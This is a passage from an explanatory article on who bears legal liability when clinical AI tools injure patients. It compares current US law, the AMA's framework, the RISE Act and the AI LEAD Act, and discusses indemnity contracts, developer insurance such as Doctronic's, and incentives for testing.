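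Almost all AI devices reach the market through the second kind of review. By about 2024 only three had gone through premarket approval, so this defense protects few developers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it covers novel devices that the FDA authorizes through a separate route called De Novo. Some software that advises doctors isn't legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it and the defense can't block a claim.

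### Contracts that leave the loss with the hospital

If the patient wins damages from the hospital, the hospital's contract with the developer may determine who ultimately bears the loss. The most important term is often an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. If a jury awards $1 million against the hospital, the hospital could recover all of it under an indemnity from the developer. If the hospital had instead indemnified the developer, it could have to reimburse the developer for damages the patient won from the developer.

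The company selling the AI usually supplies the contract, according to advice to medical practices reported by Healio (2024). The adviser told practices to "push back hard" and demand an indemnity for the system's errors. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that developers may resist a broad indemnity, especially when they use one client's data to improve models for others. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to insist, but a small practice often has to accept the standard terms or buy a different product.

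Even a generous indemnity protects a hospital only up to the amount the developer can pay. Medical Economics (2026) reports that most investment in health care AI goes to startups, many of which have little operating history. If a startup promises to cover all damages from its tool's mistakes but has $2 million in the bank and no insurance, a $5 million judgment against the hospital would leave it at least $3 million short.

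In a 2026 opinion piece on KevinMD, a website for health professionals, a clinician complains that some developers disclaim all responsibility and leave the clinician's license at risk for their model's mistakes. The clinician argues that this was tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. Doctors were always subject to discipline by a medical board, so a contract can't transfer that discipline to them, but it can ensure that the developer loses nothing while the doctor faces both a lawsuit and an investigation.

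AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have made these negotiations harder. Anderson described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control the agents and who will answer for them. Hospitals worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

### Three answers to the same question

The table applies present law and three proposals to the radiologist who used a required tool as intended.

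| | Does the doctor pay? | Does the hospital pay? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in most states | Only if negligent | For an employee's negligence or its own | Possibly, if the tool was defective, but the claim is hard to win |
| American Medical Association policy | No | Yes, because it required the tool | Yes, with insurance behind it |
| RISE Act | Only if negligent | As now | No, if it met the disclosure conditions |
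| AI LEAD Act | Only if negligent | As now, with added liability if it altered or deliberately misused the tool | Yes, if the tool was defective |

A careful radiologist is not negligent, so under current law an injured patient may receive nothing unless she can prove that the hospital chose its AI tool carelessly or that the tool was defective.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, wants liability to fall on those who control the risks. At the end of October, the AMA (2026) announced a framework that gives doctors, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities. Tanner summarizes its principle: accountability should rest with whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument about accidents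 in general, proposing that the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's complaint that people expect doctors to prevent AI from harming patients, even though much of a tool's development and use is outside doctors' control. This is close to Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts. Otherwise, a developer could publicly accept liability to the patient and then pass it back to the hospital through a private contract.

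Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA called for federal and state laws based on this principle. They would protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. It thinks a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of an AI product should be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

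In the AMA's best example, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used. The argument for full protection is weaker in the mammogram case, because the radiologist has the same image as the tool.

The proposal also depends on what "as intended" means, and the developer normally writes the instructions. If they require a radiologist to examine every image independently and never rely on a "normal" result, the developer could argue that any radiologist who missed a visible tumor had misused the tool. A law could prevent this by basing intended use on how the developer expected people to use the tool in practice, including how many scans an hour it promised in its sales material.

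A state legislature could also adopt only half the package, protecting doctors but leaving product liability law unchanged. Patients would then lose one defendant without gaining another. Requiring developers to carry insurance wouldn't solve this, because liability insurance generally pays only when the insured company is liable. The AMA's plan therefore helps patients only if the law also makes it practical to win a claim against the developer or the hospital.

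### The RISE Act: disclosure in return for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. The bill would give an AI developer immunity from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for developers with a duty to disclose how their models work.

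To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, intended uses, performance and known limitations, and the specification sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation, and update its disclosures within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant way the product fails. A developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly, engaged in willful misconduct or committed fraud.

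Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that predictable rules would encourage safer development. Professionals would keep their duty to verify the output and stand behind their advice, and the disclosures would help them choose which tools to use. This reasoning works fairly well for a lawyer who picks a research tool and can look up every case it cites, but badly for the radiologist, whose hospital chose the tool and requires its use. A model card might show that the tool misses 8 percent of tumors, but the radiologist still wouldn't know which of the images it labeled normal contain one.

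The bill has made little progress. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still lists it as being with the Senate Commerce Committee. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

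### The AI LEAD Act: treating AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A company that uses someone else's AI could face the same liability as the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

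The bill covers AI in general, and concern about chatbots that had harmed teenagers was a major reason for it. In medicine, it would mainly settle whether software is a product or a service. The EU's new directive also settles this, and does more to help patients prove their claims.

Under this bill, as under the EU directive, one missed tumor wouldn't prove that the tool was defective. The patient would probably need the developer's test results, the hospital's records and an expert who could suggest a better design. The radiologist would get no immunity, so the patient's lawyer might sue everyone and let the defendants blame one another. The AI LEAD Act faces the same January deadline as the RISE Act.

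### Doctronic: a developer with malpractice insurance

In Utah, a company called Doctronic has accepted some of this risk without waiting for Congress. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions under an agreement the state announced in January 2026. The system asks the patient questions and can send an approved renewal to a pharmacy. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone, and the system is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

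Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner this might signal that more technology companies will accept shared liability, particularly for systems that act partly on their own. Anderson also said Utah was considering a shared-liability rule.

Doctronic has a precedent in Digital Diagnostics, which carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries arising from its AI system, which checks images of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Both companies sell AI that does a narrow task without a doctor approving each result. Such a company can't easily argue that a doctor made the final decision, and an insurer can estimate how often a narrow task will go wrong. Neither condition holds for a general system that advises doctors on any patient.

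Insurance could also improve safety before anyone is hurt. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to examine the developer's testing and to charge more for a worse product. A hospital could then treat a developer's cheap, generous cover as a sign of quality. But policies have limits and exclusions, so a developer's insurance may not pay every injured patient in full.

Many doctors dislike the Utah model even though it could relieve them of liability. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws requiring that AI tools work with a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA therefore wants doctors to control how AI is used but not to pay when it fails. These positions are compatible if the failure comes from something the doctor couldn't see, such as poor training data, but they conflict if the doctor had the authority and information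 to correct the error, because the AMA's own principle would then make the doctor liable.

### Developers' testing and hospitals' purchasing

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on further testing and prevent ten injuries, each worth $500,000 in damages. The testing would save $5 million in harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. The developer's financial reason to do it depends on how much of that harm it would have to pay for:

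| Share of the damages the developer expects to pay | Damages it avoids by testing | Is the $2 million worth spending? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No |
| 25% | $1.25 million | No |
| 50% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 100% | $5 million | Yes |

The RISE Act would put a qualifying developer in the first row of the table, although published performance data might still give it a reason to test its tools if hospitals refused to buy poor ones. The AI LEAD Act would move the developer down, but perhaps only to the second row if most patients couldn't prove a defect or afford to try. That Act's effect on testing therefore depends on the burden of proof as well as on whom patients can sue.

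Testing also has to continue after the sale, because a tool may perform worse as patients or scanners change. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers to do this monitoring, since hospitals have trouble finding flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices, but it doesn't oversee all the AI that hospitals use.

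The AMA's rule on required products would give hospitals a strong reason to choose tools carefully, but it could also discourage them from adopting a good one. For example, a hospital might have 100 diagnostic injuries a year and have to pay for 30 of them. If a new tool reduced the injuries to 60, but the hospital had to pay for 40 because it required the tool, it would pay for more injuries than before even though fewer patients were injured.

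The hospital might respond by calling the tool optional while giving radiologists more scans than anyone could finish without it. A sensible law would treat that as required use. The law could also limit the hospital's liability to errors the tool introduced, excluding those a radiologist would have made alone, though the two are hard to separate in a single case.

Courts have been cautious about how much product testing to expect of hospitals. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants its doctor had selected. The court left open a negligence claim but worried that hospitals would duplicate the FDA's work with much less data. That concern is weaker for AI that the FDA never reviewed, or whose accuracy varies from one hospital to another. A hospital can compare the tool's results with its own patients'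 later diagnoses, even though it can't redo the developer's research.

### Would protected doctors stop checking?

The main objection to the AMA's proposal is that a doctor who can't be sued for following the AI has less reason to question it. The signature on the report would then protect patients even less than it does now. Lummis's bill rests on the opposite view, that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give.

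Liu and Wu's experiment gives the objection only weak support. Physicians who read that they shared responsibility with the developers did worse than the control group, though perhaps by chance, and those who read that they were fully responsible did no better. Under any liability rule, a hospital could use the reminders that seemed to help most.

Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA argued in an interview with TechNation that liability belongs with whoever is best able to reduce the risk, who is often not the end user. A radiologist who fears being sued can look harder at an image but can't retrain the model or lengthen the shift. Under the AMA's proposal, a doctor who ignored the instructions could still be sued, and a medical board could still discipline one who was careless. The AMA adds that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI, which deprives patients of a benefit if the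 tool is good.

This reply is persuasive for errors the doctor had little chance of catching. But a doctor who took reasonable care is already supposed to win a negligence case, so the shield would change the outcome mainly where jurors misjudge the doctor's care or where defendants settle to avoid that risk. In the brain-bleed experiment, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. Those jurors may have been too harsh, or they may have thought a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed.

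A narrower shield could protect doctors from errors hidden in the AI's inputs or design while leaving them liable for carelessly missing what they could have seen themselves. The radiologist would still have to show that she examined the mammogram properly. If the hospital had given her 30 seconds per image, her lawyer could use that workload as evidence against the hospital.
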